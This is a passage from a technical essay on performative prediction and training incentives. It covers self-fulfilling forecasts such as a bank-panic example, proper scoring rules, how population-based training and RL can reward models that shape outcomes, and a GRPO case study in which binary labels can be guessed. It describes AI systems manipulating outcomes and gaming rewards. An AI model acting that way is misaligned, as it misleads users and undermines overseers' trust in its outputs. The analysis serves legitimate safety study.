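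How far this goes may depend on how much reward training a model gets. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes during fine-tuning, which suggests that later training mostly draws out existing abilities. They cite another in which small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Networks trained only by reinforcement learning, with no human text and so no characters to imitate, have become superhuman at Go. Enough reward training could therefore produce goals that no character in the text had.

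### Forecasts that change the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study forecasts that influence what they predict. Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, $\ell$ its loss, and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results when people use the model. Its performative risk is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right].$$

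A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged.

Suppose the customers of a shaky bank read a published forecast of whether it will fail this year. If the forecast is below 0.9, most of them stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.5. If it is 0.9 or higher, they withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.95. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.95 are both self-fulfilling, but the second has a much lower expected loss:

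| Forecast | Chance of failure once published | Expected loss once published | Expected loss on records from calm years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.92 nats | 0.92 nats |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 nats | 1.52 nats |

The last column applies to training on fixed text. If half of the banks in the records failed, a forecast of 0.95 has an average loss of 1.52 nats, and training pushes it back towards 0.5. If the records came from a panic, training would favour 0.95, but only because those banks had already failed. Causing a panic would not lower the model's loss in either case.

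Fixed text doesn't teach a model to ignore its influence, however. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) points out that the training data contain no cases in which the model's forecast affected the outcome, or in which it should have but didn't. The model's behavior when someone asks for a real forecast therefore depends on how it generalizes. For example, a model that predicts share prices might take into account that its users will sell if it predicts a fall. If it then looks for the forecast most likely to come true, it could choose one that causes the fall it predicts.

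Retraining on new data brings the forecast's effects into training, but it still doesn't favour the panic. If the published forecast is 0.5, half of the banks fail and the retrained model forecasts 0.5 again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is suitably curved and the data change only slightly when the model changes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends convergence to any online learning method whose average regret shrinks to zero. But a stable model can still score badly, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding stable models end up at the highest performative risk.

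The forecast with the best score can be inaccurate. In a version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads with probability $0.7 + 0.2(q - 0.5)$, where $q$ is the forecast, and the loss is the squared error. Retraining from a forecast of 0.5 gives 0.7, then 0.74, and settles at 0.75, which is accurate. But the forecast with the lowest loss is 0.83, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the loss by more than the forecast's inaccuracy raises it.

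Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this is a general problem. A proper scoring rule makes honest forecasts score best in expectation only when forecasts don't affect outcomes. With two possible outcomes and forecasts that have limited influence on them, one can design a rule whose highest-scoring forecasts are as close to accurate as desired. This is impossible with more than two outcomes, and a next-token forecast covers tens of thousands.

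### Training loops that reward influence

A system can learn to exploit the influence of its forecasts if some part of training compares results after those forecasts have had their effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built simple tests of when this happens. In one, a model predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But a forecast above 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict at the next step.

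Ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this, because each update reduces only the current error. Adding population-based training changed the result, even though the loss function stayed the same. This method trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Learners that had made their own later tasks easier scored better, so the procedure copied them.

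Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a game where an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the reward on the next move by a full point. Agents trained only on the immediate reward normally defected, but population-based training often produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also counted only the immediate reward, yet in three runs out of five the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time. The agent mostly repeated its moves, so it tended to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards were higher, and this inflated the estimated value of cooperation. Setting the horizon to one step therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

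Rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own influence, largely prevented the problem in these tests. It didn't work well in the simulation of a news recommender.

For the bank, the loops compare as follows:

| Training loop | Pressure towards a forecast of 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Training on fixed records from calm years | None |
| Retraining on records that reflect earlier forecasts | None, if the earlier forecasts were below 0.9 |
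| Publishing several models' forecasts for different banks and keeping the best scorer | Yes, if one of them forecasts 0.9 or more |
| Reinforcement learning on accuracy after publication | Yes, if exploration tries forecasts that high |

In the last two rows, the forecast is an action with consequences, and the log score works as an outcome reward. A system that only makes predictions can then satisfy premises that fail for pretraining, such as the premise that actions change later states. But a high score wouldn't show that the system has a model of how customers react, because selecting the best of several models can yield the forecast of 0.95 by luck.

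### A worked check of a reasoning model

*Euston* (2026) describes a training run simple enough to check in full. The researchers started from an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, and trained it with GRPO on mathematical questions whose answers are "True" or "False". The model writes out its reasoning and puts its answer in a box. It gets a reward of 1 if the boxed answer matches the known label and 0 otherwise, and no other model acts as a judge. The drift penalty has a coefficient of 0.001. Here are short answers to the five questions for pretraining and for this reward stage:

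| Question | Pretraining | Reward for verified answers |
|---|---|---|
| What are the action and the outcome? | A distribution over the next token; only its score | A sampled token; whether the final answer matches |
| What else does the action affect? | Nothing | Later tokens in the same answer |
| How many goals are there? | One: match the text | One: match the label |
| Where do the side conditions come from? | Forecasts need no exploration; nothing forces a compact memory | Exploration depends on the starting model; nothing forces a compact memory |
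| What kind of conclusion follows? | Probabilities one can read from the forecasts | Information that the answers carry about the labels |

Low pretraining loss still doesn't show that the model chooses tokens well, and an accurate model of how each token extends the text would contain almost no mathematics. Unlike in pretraining, the model reads its own reasoning, so a step that earns no reward by itself can be worth taking. But the model's choices change nothing outside the answer, and it can reach either label until it commits to one. There are no resources to gather and no shutdown to avoid, so the power-seeking theorems have no interesting consequences here. The labels are also fixed, so the model can't make an answer correct by giving it. Both conclusions would need to be rechecked if developers gave the model tools, or released several versions and kept the one that users rated highest.

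The world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues requires different goals in the same situation, but here each question has only one goal. The reward also reveals less than prediction loss does, because it amounts to a single bet at even odds instead of bets at every threshold. If the evidence in a question makes "True" 70% likely, the best policy answers "True" nearly every time, as with the biased coin. With a penalty this weak, even a small difference in expected reward outweighs the starting model's preferences. (GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so 0.001 isn't exactly the $\beta$ of the formula, but the conclusion is the same.) The probability the model gives to "True" then no longer indicates how likely the statement is to be true. This fits the loss of calibration that *CARE-RFT* associates with training without a penalty.

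Exploration is the side condition most likely to fail. If the starting model gives the right label to a misleading question 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 samples contain no correct answer. In those groups, GRPO has no above-average answer to reinforce. Labels can also be too easy to guess. With only two options, faulty reasoning often reaches the right answer and receives the full reward.

Some conclusions follow from the model's measured accuracy. If it answers 90% of new questions correctly and half of the labels are "True", its average regret on such questions is at most 10%, and its answers carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the labels, out of a possible 1 bit. But that information could come from sound reasoning, memorized results, or a difference in how people word true and false statements. To tell these apart, researchers would have to reword the questions, test the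 model on statements it can't have seen, and check whether changing its intermediate steps changes its answers.
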